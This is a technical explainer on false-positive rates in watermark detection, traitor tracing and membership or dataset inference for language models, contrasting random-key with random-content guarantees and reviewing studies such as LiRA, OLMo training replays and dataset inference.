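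A random-content test limits $R_{\text{content}}(u)$ for the key in use, and a random-key test limits $R_{\text{key}}(x)$ for the content under test. If content and key are independent, the average of $R_{\text{content}}$ over keys equals the average of $R_{\text{key}}$ over content, but the individual values can be very different.

Anna's coin tosses show how different the two rates can be. With her threshold of sixteen agreements, $R_{\text{key}}$ is 0.59% for every list that Ben could hand in. Suppose that Anna uses one notebook for a whole school, and that every pupil writes heads, tails, heads, tails to the end. All the lists get the same score. With most notebooks she accuses nobody, but with about six in a thousand she accuses the whole school, so $R_{\text{content}}$ is either 0% or 100% for any particular notebook.

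$R_{\text{content}}$ can also be low when $R_{\text{key}}$ is high for some content. Suppose that a faulty detector accepts every completely black image, whatever the key, and makes no other mistakes. If one unmarked image in a million is black, $R_{\text{content}}$ is one in a million for every key. But $R_{\text{key}}$ for a black image is 100%, so someone whose photographs of dark rooms come out completely black has no protection from false positives. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, defines the false-positive rate for any fixed content, arguing that a rate which holds only for some distribution of content may conceal that a detector flags certain kinds of content much more often than others.

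### What the tester has to know

To calculate $R_{\text{content}}$, the tester needs to know how the detector behaves on all the unmarked content it will be used on, which is hard to establish. The tester can set the threshold using a sample, but the result holds only for similar content.

Dao and colleagues tried this with a detector for SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark. They set its threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. On other passages from the same collection, the average rate over 1,000 keys was 1.1%. It was 0.4% on Wikipedia, 20% on proceedings of the European Parliament and 34% on Python code. Dao and colleagues suspect that companies deploy this version of the detector, but could not confirm it.

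To compute $R_{\text{key}}$, the tester needs only the distribution of the key, which the owner chose and therefore knows exactly. The tester can draw many other keys, score the same content with each, and count how many score at least as high as the real key. Sometimes a formula gives the rate directly. For example, if the owner draws the key's direction uniformly from the sphere, the cone formula is exact for every image, even one with heavily biased coefficients, because the key's direction is isotropic even though real images are not. Merhav and Sabbag noted this advantage in 2007, writing that a random watermark makes it possible to design an asymptotically optimal detector for an individual piece of content without assuming any statistical model of it.

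The number of possible keys limits how strong this evidence can be. If all keys are equally likely, the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of keys, because the real key always counts as one that scores at least as high as itself. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of marking tools, this limit affected 16-bit marks. Even a perfect match has probability $2^{-16}$ of occurring by chance, or about 1 in 65,000, so no threshold could reach the benchmark's target of one in a million.

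### Three neural detectors and a million images

Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025) examined both definitions in an appendix to *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*. The paper's own method steers an image generator towards pictures in which an existing detector will find a mark. The method is therefore only as trustworthy as the detector's false-positive rate. Given a feature vector $\phi(x)$ extracted from an image and a score $s$, they define two p-values:

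$$p_X=\Pr_X[s(\phi(X),u)>s(\phi(x),u)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_U=\Pr_U[s(\phi(x),U)>s(\phi(x),u)].$$

They began with $p_X$, the random-content version. Their detectors were Videoseal, TrustMark and Stable Signature, which builds a mark into the last stage of an image generator. For the cone formula to give a correct $p_X$, the detector's outputs on unmarked images must have mean zero and no preferred direction. Gesny and colleagues ran each detector on a million images and calculated

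$$b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi(x_i)-b)(\phi(x_i)-b)^{\top}.$$

The vector $b$ is the bias, or average output, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the outputs vary together. All three detectors failed the requirement in their original form (for Stable Signature, this means without the correction its developers had supplied). Their outputs were strongly biased, strongly correlated, or both.

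Gesny and colleagues then drew ten random keys and scored all one million images with each. The false-positive rate over these ten million scores agreed well with the formula. But pooling the scores estimates the rate averaged over keys, and choosing keys at random makes that average about right even when the detector is biased, so the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds.

The problem appeared when they matched the key to the bias by setting each entry of the key to the sign ($+1$ or $-1$) of the corresponding entry of $b$. With this key, the detectors' stated false-positive rate was $10^{-6}$, but the real rate was about $10^{-2}$.

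To see why, split the correlation into two parts:

$$u^{\top}\phi(x)=u^{\top}b+u^{\top}(\phi(x)-b).$$

The term $u^{\top}b$ is the same for every image. For a random key of plus and minus ones, it is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is $\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}$. For the matched key it is $\sum|b_i|$, which can be up to $\sqrt M$ times larger when the detector has $M$ outputs. Videoseal has 256 outputs, so the shift could be up to 16 times the typical size. A random draw would almost never produce this key, but anyone who can run the detector on many ordinary photographs can construct it.

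A developer would have a reason to do so, because the shift also raises the scores of marked images, which makes the mark seem to survive editing better. A benchmark that doesn't check the claimed false-positive rate would rank the dishonestly chosen key first.

### Whitening

The repair is to subtract the bias and remove the correlations. Gesny and colleagues factor the covariance matrix as $\Sigma=LL^{\top}$, where $L$ is lower triangular, and replace the detector's output with

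$$\phi_w(x)=L^{-1}(\phi(x)-b).$$

On the images used to estimate $b$ and $\Sigma$, the new output has mean zero and covariance $L^{-1}\Sigma(L^{-1})^{\top} = I$, so its components are uncorrelated and each has variance one. After whitening, the measured false-positive rates matched the formula on two collections of a million images each, for every key used.

That is good evidence at rates such as one in a thousand, but weak evidence at one in a million, where the formula predicts one false positive per collection. Gesny and colleagues acknowledge that they could check the formula only down to about $10^{-6}$, but their main comparison reports power at an extrapolated false-positive rate of $10^{-10}$.

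Whitening also depends on the images used to estimate $b$ and $\Sigma$. Dao and colleagues raise this objection to Stable Signature's correction, which its developers based on natural photographs. Dao and colleagues found that bias varied with the type of image. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the real rate was above 1.5% for 0.4% of Videoseal's keys on everyday photographs and for 4.3% on chest X-rays.

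### Tree-Ring and the move to random keys

Tree-Ring, another watermark for generated images, hides rings of secret values in the Fourier transform (the frequency pattern) of the random noise the generator starts from. To test an image, the detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise. It then measures that noise's squared distance from the secret rings, and a small distance suggests that the image is marked.

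The original p-values assume that an unmarked image would yield independent Gaussian noise. Gesny and colleagues found that the formula counted all Fourier coefficients as independent, although those of real-valued noise come in mirrored pairs, so half of them repeat the other half. They also found that the secret pattern lacked this mirror symmetry. Fixing both faults made the p-values correct for Gaussian noise. For 1,300 real photographs, however, the p-values were still abnormally low, which leads to false accusations, because the noise recovered from a photograph isn't Gaussian.

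Dao and colleagues found the opposite error, with the formula overstating the false-positive rate. In their tests, a threshold with a nominal rate of 1% flagged between 0.25% and 0.48% of unmarked images, averaged over 1,000 keys.

Switching to $p_U$ solves the problem without any model of photographs. Suppose that ring $j$ has $D_j$ independent coefficients, that the detector recovers the values $\hat z_{ij}$ from the image, and that the secret value of the ring is $U_j$. If $\lambda_j$ is the average of the recovered values in the ring, then

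$$\sum_{i=1}^{D_j}|\hat z_{ij}-U_j|^2=D_j|U_j-\lambda_j|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{D_j}|\hat z_{ij}-\lambda_j|^2 .$$

The last sum does not involve the key, so it is constant for a given image. The owner drew $U_j$ from a complex Gaussian distribution, so the remaining term is a weighted chi-squared variable with a known offset. Summing over the rings gives a distribution whose tail Gesny and colleagues can compute to any precision with a method from 1962, however strange the recovered noise looks.

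For Stable Signature, TrustMark and Videoseal, they argue that $p_U$ follows from the same cone formula as $p_X$ because the score is symmetric in the key and the features. This holds exactly only if the key's direction is uniform on the sphere. A Videoseal key made of 256 entries of ±1 has $2^{256}$ possible values, so no random-key p-value can be below about $10^{-77}$. The cone formula can give much smaller values, but the difference hardly matters at a threshold of $10^{-6}$.

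Gaussian Shading, a related scheme, is an example of how easily the two definitions get mixed up. Its detector converts the recovered noise into bits with a secret stream cipher and counts how many match the expected ones. Gesny and colleagues list its p-value under random content, and of the generator-based schemes they examined there, it is the only one whose p-value they consider sound. But the bits behave like fair coin tosses because of the cipher's secret key, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the photographs.

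### An average over keys can hide bad keys

A random-key guarantee has its own weakness when somebody draws one key and uses it for years. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a company that draws one of the bad keys will falsely flag 10% of human writing for as long as it keeps that key.

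They measured how often this happens by drawing 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks and testing them on up to 10,000 unmarked items from each collection. They called a key bad if a nominal 1% test had a real false-positive rate above 1.5%. The clearest case is GaussMark, whose key is random noise added to a language model's weights. For every fixed text, its score has exactly the right distribution over keys. On chat logs from a computer help forum, its false-positive rate averaged 0.99% across keys, but 17% of the keys were bad.

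Some keys produce more false positives than others because human texts resemble one another. Many text watermarks use the key and the preceding token to select a green list, the part of the vocabulary that the watermark favours at that position. The detector counts green tokens. In English, "the" precedes a large share of nouns, so a key that puts many common nouns on the green list after "the" raises the score of almost every English text. For one such watermark, 15% of keys were bad on patent documents, although the average false-positive rate was slightly below 1%.

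Using the four preceding tokens instead of one makes each context much rarer. In a simplified version of the same watermark, this change eliminated bad keys on ordinary web text and reduced them from 8.1% to 1.6% on code, where licence notices and templates repeat long phrases. But editing a single word also disturbs more of the mark.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) reports the same effect in terms of the threshold. For one existing detector, the score needed for an actual false-positive rate of 1% ranged from 1.75 to 2.98 depending on the key. However, bad keys are not inevitable. *DenMark* (2026), which watermarks text from a different kind of language model, tested 100 keys at a nominal rate of 1% and found none with an actual rate above 0.98%. Its threshold was conservative, with an average rate of about 0.6%, and 100 keys are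 too few to rule out a small percentage of bad ones.

An owner who can't check every kind of content can use a stricter threshold. Suppose a test accuses when the random-key p-value is at most $t$, so that the average of $R_{\text{content}}$ over keys is at most $t$. Markov's inequality then gives

$$\Pr_U[R_{\text{content}}(U)>a]\le\frac{t}{a},$$

because if more than a fraction $t/a$ of keys had rates above $a$, those keys alone would push the average above $t$. To keep an overall rate of $\alpha$, the owner can allow half of it for drawing a bad key and half for a false positive from a good key. This means setting $a=\alpha/2$ and $t=\alpha^2/4$. For a 1% rate, the test should accuse only at p-values below 0.0025%. *AutoMark* (2026), a system in which AI agents invent text watermarks, had already used this adjustment. Dao and colleagues found no bad keys at the stricter threshold. On passages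 of 1,000 tokens, power fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green-list watermark and from 99.4% to 89.4% for GaussMark.

Lowering the target false-positive rate reduces detection power more when the target is already small. For the spread-spectrum mark with 10,000 coefficients, lowering it from $10^{-6}$ to $2.5\times10^{-13}$ would cut the chance of detecting a half-strength mark from 60% to about 1%.

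None of this helps against a dishonest owner, because Markov's inequality also assumes a random draw. If 10% of keys are bad, someone who tries fifty keys on sample texts will find at least one bad key more than 99% of the time. Framing a particular suspect is even easier. If Anna sees Ben's list before she tosses her coin, she can keep filling notebooks until one agrees with it in sixteen places, which takes about 169 attempts on average. She can then show the court that notebook and correctly state that a random one would match Ben's list with probability 0.59%. That probability is meaningful only if she drew just one key, before she could see what she was going to test.

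### Tracing one leak among many suspects

Leak tracing has relied on random keys for decades, and it adds the problem of having many suspects. If the studio compares one leaked file with $r$ independently drawn keys, each at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^r,$$

a formula that *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) uses for detectors with several keys. With a million recipients and a rate of one in a million, it gives 63%.

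Several recipients may also cooperate by comparing their copies, finding where they differ, and mixing the versions into a file that matches nobody's copy exactly. Gábor Tardos published a code for this situation in 2003. The studio divides the film into $\ell$ segments and hides one bit in each. For segment $i$ it draws a probability $p_i$, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with probability $p_i$ and a 0 otherwise. Each recipient's string of bits is their key.

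*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) analyses a later version of the scoring rule. Where the leaked file has a 1, a recipient whose copy also has a 1 gains $\sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$, and a recipient with a 0 loses $\sqrt{p_i/(1-p_i)}$. Where the leaked file has a 0, a recipient with a 0 gains $\sqrt{p_i/(1-p_i)}$, and a recipient with a 1 loses $\sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$. A match therefore adds more to the score when the bit is rare.

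An innocent recipient's bits had no influence on the leaked file. In a segment where the file has a 1, the expected score is

$$p_i\sqrt{\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}}-(1-p_i)\sqrt{\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}=0,$$

and the variance is $(1-p_i)+p_i=1$. The same values hold where the file has a 0. Over the whole film, an innocent recipient's score has mean zero and variance $\ell$ no matter how the pirates mixed their copies. As *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes* makes explicit, the false-positive probability is over the innocent recipient's random codeword.

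The studio must now choose how much risk to accept of accusing any innocent person at all. Call this total error budget $\varepsilon$. With $n$ recipients, it can give each of them a share of $\varepsilon/n$ and set the threshold $Z$ so that an innocent recipient's score $S_j$ exceeds it with at most that probability. Then

$$\Pr[\text{some innocent recipient is accused}]\le\sum_{j}\Pr[S_j>Z]\le n\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{n}=\varepsilon .$$

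This is a union bound, and it holds even if the scores depend on one another. The shares can differ, as long as they add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

A smaller share for each suspect requires a longer code, but not by much. If the scores are roughly normal, the threshold is about $\sqrt{2\ell\ln(n/\varepsilon)}$. With Tardos's distribution for the $p_i$, a group of $c$ pirates together gains about $2/\pi$ per segment on average, so at least one of them should score around $2\ell/(\pi c)$ or more. Setting this equal to the threshold gives

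$$\ell\approx\frac{\pi^2}{2}\,c^2\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon},$$

the asymptotic length that *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) lists. Tardos's original construction had a constant of 100 instead of $\pi^2/2$, or about 4.9. According to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013), no scheme can get below 2 when there are many pirates.

For ten pirates and a total allowed error probability of one in a thousand, the formula gives about 3,400 segments if there is one suspect and 10,200 if there are a million. Dividing the allowed error among a million suspects makes the code only three times as long. The number of pirates matters far more, since doubling it quadruples the length.

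### Putting a model in place of the image

Nothing in the random-key calculation requires the fixed object to be a picture or a film. Gesny and colleagues could ignore the statistics of photographs because they held one photograph fixed and asked how other keys would have scored on it. A trained language model can take the photograph's place. If $\theta$ is the suspect model and $s(\theta,u)$ measures how strongly it responds to the mark made with key $u$, the p-value is

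$$p(\theta,u)=\Pr_U[s(\theta,U)\ge s(\theta,u)].$$

Suppose the news publisher draws its key at random before it puts any marked articles online. A company that trains a chatbot without those articles, or anything derived from them, has no information about the key. The finished model is therefore independent of the key, however large it is and whatever else the company trained it on. To calculate the false-positive rate, the publisher needs to know only which other keys it could have drawn, not how other innocent models behave.

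## Why the null hypothesis is hard to define for a trained model

The news publisher put most of the articles it wants to protect online before anyone thought of marking them. Those articles have no key whose score the publisher could compare with the scores of other keys. It can still try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set. A low loss on an article may mean that the model trained on it, or only that the article is easy to predict. To tell the difference, the publisher needs to know how the same model would have behaved had it been trained without the article.

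Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can find this out, and that membership inference therefore can't prove training on ordinary, unmarked data. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An accusation is convincing only if the owner can show that the test has a low false-positive rate.
2. That rate is a probability over models trained without the disputed data.
3. Nobody outside the company can produce such models, because the training data and methods are secret and a large training run costs too much to repeat.
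4. The substitutes that researchers have proposed for the missing models measure a different rate.

Nearly everyone would agree that an accuser has to show a low false-positive rate, but people disagree about which distribution should define that rate and whether a substitute for that distribution can be good enough.

### A coin toss that defines the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis "the company did not train its model on this article" does not give a single null distribution until someone decides which training sets it covers. It is true of a model trained only on cookbooks, and also of a model trained on every other newspaper in the country, including three that reprinted the article. The first model would predict the article poorly, while the second might reproduce it word for word. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the null hypothesis should cover every training set that lacks the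 record, including sets with a near-copy of it and unrealistic sets with $2^{100}$ records.

Their solution is to imagine two worlds that differ in one respect. Suppose that the company has collected a dataset $D$ that includes the disputed record $x$. It then tosses a fair coin. On heads it removes $x$ and trains on $D_0 = D\setminus\{x\}$, and on tails it trains on $D_1 = D$. The null hypothesis is that the model $f$ came from $D_0$, and the alternative is that it came from $D_1$. The coin stands for ordinary accidents, such as a crawler that skipped a page or a filter that removed copyrighted text. If the tester computes a score $T(f,x)$ and accuses when it falls in a region $S$, the false-positive rate is

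$$\Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big].$$

The record and the rest of the data are fixed. The randomness comes from training, for example from the model's initial weights and the order of the data.

This settles the question of near-copies, though not in the owner's favour, because everything else the company collected stays in both worlds. If the company also collected a reprint of the article from another website, a model can have memorised the article even when the null hypothesis is true, and a calibrated test must not flag it. Such a test will have little power, because the two worlds hardly differ. The publisher could let $x$ stand for the article and all its copies, since Zhang and colleagues allow $x$ to be a whole collection. It would then have to decide whether a paraphrase, a long quotation or a summary counts as a copy.

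Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, show how a defendant could use near-copies to challenge a membership inference test in court. In their scenario, an investigator tells a judge that certain records were in a model's training set, citing a test with a low false-positive rate over a whole dataset. The defendant then produces records that closely resemble the disputed ones but were certainly not in the training set, and the test often flags these too. In their experiments with image classifiers, the false-positive rate on such near-copies was up to several thousand times the rate on the full dataset. They conclude that the tests can identify a kind of record that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify the exact record.

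Forensic science has a similar problem. The probability that an innocent person's DNA matches a sample depends on the population, so analysts account for the relevant one. In studies of firearm matching, examiners wrongly matched ammunition to a gun in 0.02% of cases when the right gun was always among the choices, and in 1.5% when it might be missing. Similarly, a membership test with a low false positive rate on text in general may have a high one on news reports of the same event.

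The coin toss defines the null hypothesis, but the owner still doesn't know the null distribution, because it depends on the unknown contents of $D_0$. A careful publisher would need a bound that holds for every training set the company could plausibly have assembled.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

In a laboratory, researchers control the training data and can train models with and without the data in question as often as they like. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in this setting, for instance to check whether a privacy defence works.

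Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, took their test, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, directly from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The ideal score would be the probability of the suspect model among models trained with the record, divided by its probability among models trained without it. Nobody can calculate such probabilities for a network with millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore reduce each model to a single number, the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct answer for the record, rescaled as

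$$\phi=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is roughly normally distributed from one model to the next.

They then train 256 "shadow models", each on a random half of the available data, so that 128 have seen any particular record and 128 have not. For each record they fit one normal curve to the values of $\phi$ from the models that saw it, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the values from the models that didn't. If $\phi^*$ is the suspect model's value and $g$ is the normal density, the score is

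$$\Lambda=\frac{g(\phi^*;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}})}{g(\phi^*;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}})}.$$

A version that needs less compute uses only models trained without the record. The null distribution is estimated from these models and used to calculate the probability that such a model would reach $\phi^*$ or higher, which is an ordinary p-value. Some tests for federated learning, in which several parties train one model together, also use reference models this way.

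The older method classified a record as training data whenever its loss fell below a single threshold used for all records. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which should have been the clearest cases, only 48% had been in the training set. Easy photographs have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them. LiRA corrects for this by using two loss distributions for each photograph, one for models trained on it and one for models trained without it. It identified 8.4% of the training photographs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 2.2% at a rate of 0.001%. For a small language model and sentences from Wikipedia, it identified 1.4% and 0.09% of the training sentences at the same two rates.

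A very small false-positive rate is hard to guarantee even with 256 CIFAR-10 models, which take about a day to train at about six minutes each. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that the original evaluation chose its threshold using the suspect model's scores on records whose membership was already known, which an accuser would not have. They instead set the threshold from the other 255 models, and used standard techniques to keep all the models from overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a nominal false-positive rate of 0.001% became an actual rate that averaged 0.033% and varied enormously between models. If one in a hundred candidate photographs had been in the training set, about a third of the accusations would have been false.

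### Two attempts at scale

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether membership tests do badly on language models only because researchers lack the compute to train reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

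They measured success mainly by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Half of all the candidates were training records, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. For a model with 140 million parameters, the 1,000 highest-scoring records included 713 training records, so the test clearly detects something, but the other 287 would have been false positives.

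A year later, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to performing the imaginary coin toss on a real training run. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data, the code and the random seeds that fix the data order. They grouped their own documents into 7,814 pairs of similar type, length and difficulty, and used a coin toss to choose one document from each pair. They then repeated a late training stage of 50 billion tokens, replacing a small part of the data with the chosen documents. The institute's own run, with the same seed and otherwise the same data, showed how the model behaved without those documents.

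For documents that the model saw once, the comparison with this twin gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined score detected 8.8%. Calibrating the threshold separately for each type of document raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4%. An outsider couldn't have the exact twin, but using a reference model trained on the same data in a different order preserved 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing.

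Collections were much easier to detect than single documents. Thirteen pairs were enough for 80% power at a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate is far too high for a serious accusation, but if the differences within pairs are roughly normal, reaching a rate of one in a million would take only four or five times as many pairs. This is encouraging for an owner who has a large archive and a closely matched reference model, but no outsider has such a reference for ChatGPT or Claude.

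Banaei and colleagues also found that the new model had become better at predicting arXiv papers (scientific preprints) that nobody had inserted, which is a problem for anyone who compares two models directly. This improvement was almost twice the extra improvement that inserted papers showed over their held-out partners. Training on some arXiv papers makes a model better at predicting arXiv papers in general, so a tester with an imperfect reference model could mistake familiarity with a subject for training on a particular document.

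Both studies also measured their false-positive rates over many outside records. Banaei and colleagues compared their model with only two models trained without the documents, the twin and the one trained in a different order. They could measure how often the test gave a positive result across documents, but not how often it would give a false positive for one chosen document over many repeated training runs.

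### Records published after the cutoff

When reference models aren't available, the simplest substitute is text that the model can't have seen. If a company stopped collecting data in April 2023, an article published that June can't be in the training set. A publisher could run its test on a thousand later articles and present the fraction wrongly flagged as the test's false-positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which testing a model on other articles gives the wrong false-positive rate. Suppose a publisher accuses a company of training on an article when the model's loss on that article is below 0.5. If the company trains without the disputed article, the model's loss on it is either 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, so the true false-positive rate for that article is 1/2. The loss on every other article outside the training set is always 1. The publisher tests a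 thousand later articles, finds no false positives, and estimates a rate of 0. Testing more articles wouldn't help, because the chance event happened once, when the company trained this model, and it affected only the disputed article.

Real losses don't behave like this, but the example shows that the publisher has replaced a probability over models with a probability over articles. The substitution could be justified if the disputed article had been drawn at random from the same pool as the others. The false-positive rate would then include the small chance of drawing the one article on which the model behaves strangely.

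Articles written after a model's training cutoff usually don't come from the same distribution as its training data, because they mention new people and events. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* that this difference can badly mislead Min-K% Prob, a test that scores a passage by its least predictable tokens. The test had reached an AUC of about 0.7 on a benchmark that compared older Wikipedia text with text written after the cutoff, but its AUC was only about 0.5 on training and held-back Wikipedia text from the same period. They then replaced the benchmark's older text with Wikipedia text that the developers had kept out of training, so the model had trained on neither set. The AUC was again about 0.7, which showed that the test had been detecting the age of the text.

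### Records matched to remove the shift

The obvious fix is to compare records that differ as little as possible. Meeus and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, compared arXiv papers from the month before the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers given only the text could not tell the two groups apart.

This removes most of the shift, but it helps few owners. The publisher could test its articles from the last weeks before the cutoff but not its archive from 2015, since nobody can now publish new articles from 2015. Recent articles are also the least likely to have left a detectable trace in the model, because other websites have had little time to copy them. A cutoff of February 2023 is only the date of the newest data. The company may have collected arXiv a year earlier, in which case none of the test papers were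 in the training set, and a negative result would not show whether the model was trained on older ones.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after the official cutoff, so the model may have seen some of the records assumed to be unseen. Such material would make the comparison group look more like training data and hide a real difference. The main weakness of matching by date is therefore lost statistical power, though an owner who matches carelessly can still make a false accusation.

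### Unpublished drafts and dataset inference

Authors often write several drafts of a chapter and publish only one, so Maini and colleagues proposed comparing how well a model predicts the published versions and the unpublished drafts. This comparison doesn't depend on dates. If the model predicts the published versions better, it may have trained on them. Their method, dataset inference, tests a whole collection because the evidence from a single passage is too weak.

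The author gives a trusted third party the published passages and a private set of unpublished ones. The third party divides each set in two. On the first halves it computes 52 membership scores for every passage and fits a linear model to learn which scores separate published from unpublished text. On the second halves it combines the scores with the learned weights, and a t-test checks whether the published passages look more like training data. It repeats this for ten random divisions and combines the p-values as

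$$p=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i).$$

The combined value is never smaller than the largest of the ten, so the method is conservative. For example, ten p-values of 0.01 give 0.096, just below the 0.1 threshold for an accusation.

Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The developers had held back some of the Pile's text from training. The test detected training on all twenty subsets of the Pile. When it compared two sets of held-back text, it never reported training, and the p-values were above 0.5. Twenty correct results can't establish a low false-positive rate, since a test with a false-positive rate of 10% would produce no false positives in twenty trials about 12% of the time. The cautious way of combining p-values is better evidence of a low rate, provided that the two sets come from the same distribution.

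This approach keeps the suspect model fixed and treats which texts the author happened to publish as the random event, so the false-positive rate doesn't have to be a probability over models. Zhang and colleagues agree that such a test can be sound, but they object that real drafts don't meet its conditions.

A final version is usually more complete and better edited than a draft, so a model may predict it better even if it was trained on neither. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) adds that the source of a dataset may no longer be available, which would prevent the owner from obtaining a matching set later.

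Publishing marked data can also cause false positives, because other texts may repeat the mark. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book could just as easily have been "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". Suppose that a company removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. Its model will still predict the Harry Potter version better than an otherwise identical Leo Osborne version, because it has learned the name from encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites. The test will then falsely indicate that the model was trained on the books.

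To find the true null distribution, somebody would have to rewrite the web as it would have been if Leo Osborne had become famous, including the names parents gave their children, and then train the model again. This is true even if the author chose the name with a perfect random number generator, because the published version influenced other people's writing and the company trained on that writing, so the model is not independent of the choice.

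How much this matters depends on the text. Few people write about a local newspaper's report on a planning meeting, so publishing it changes almost nothing else on the web. An exclusive that other newspapers quote for weeks is much more like Harry Potter. Zhang and colleagues don't measure the effect for ordinary documents. Their example shows that the owner can't assume a low false-positive rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is high in a typical case.

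### Generating the missing comparison set

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025), co-written by an author of the original dataset inference method, reports that the method could fail even in an apparently ideal case. The researchers collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and trained a model on some of them. They then used dataset inference to compare two groups of posts that the model had not seen. Every time, the test wrongly concluded that the model had been trained on one of the groups, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

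The t-test treats several passages from one post as independent evidence, although they share a subject. This is a more likely explanation than differences in topic between posts, which Zhao and colleagues blame, because they had assigned the posts at random and so the groups did not differ systematically. The measured gap also tended to grow as they took more passages from each post, which fits the t-test explanation. They also warn that a dishonest author could deliberately cause a false accusation by submitting drafts unlike the published work.

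They address this by generating the comparison set. They cut the author's texts into short passages and train a language model on some of them. The model then takes the beginning of each remaining passage and generates a new ending. The real endings are the suspect set, and the generated endings replace the unpublished drafts.

Real and generated endings still differ slightly, so Zhao and colleagues try to subtract that difference. They use one classifier to separate real endings from generated ones by text alone, and another that also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores improve the separation, they count this as evidence of training. They reject the premise that every substitute must fail, arguing that a tester can measure the difference and remove it.

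On the blog posts, the new test gave a p-value of 0.01 for text the model had trained on and 0.13 for text it had not. It also classified all sixteen subsets of the Pile correctly at a threshold of 0.05. The paper's text reports that every p-value for unseen data was above 0.1, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, the test would have wrongly identified those four as training data.

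One possible reason is that the text-only classifier is tiny, while the suspect model models natural language much better. The suspect model's scores could therefore help separate human from generated text even if it was trained on neither. For unseen European Parliament proceedings, adding these scores raised the AUC from 51.4% to 53.9%. The method also does not address the Harry Potter example, because other websites may quote the real endings but can't have quoted the generated ones.

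Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested both versions of dataset inference and a third method on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. When the comparison text came from the same distribution, the original version was right in 28 of 32 cases and had no false positives, using 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile. It produced false positives when the two sets differed, as the training and test questions of an exam benchmark often do. In the same 32 cases, the synthetic version missed all 16 instances of training and wrongly flagged four models as trained on Hacker News posts they had not seen. Zarzecki and colleagues think that 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator, but many authors have even less text.

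### Guarantees over many records

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) offers a different guarantee. It wraps existing membership tests and limits the expected share of false accusations among all the records flagged. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims for similar control using conformal inference, which compares a new score with the scores of reference cases and needs no formula for their distribution.

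These methods drop the requirement for a false-positive rate for one particular record over repeated training. A 5% limit on false discoveries is useful to a researcher who wants a list of probable training documents and can tolerate a few mistakes, but less useful to a company accused over a single article, which may be one of the mistakes. Conformal guarantees also require the reference cases to be interchangeable with the tested records that were not used in training, so the owner again needs unseen text of the same kind.

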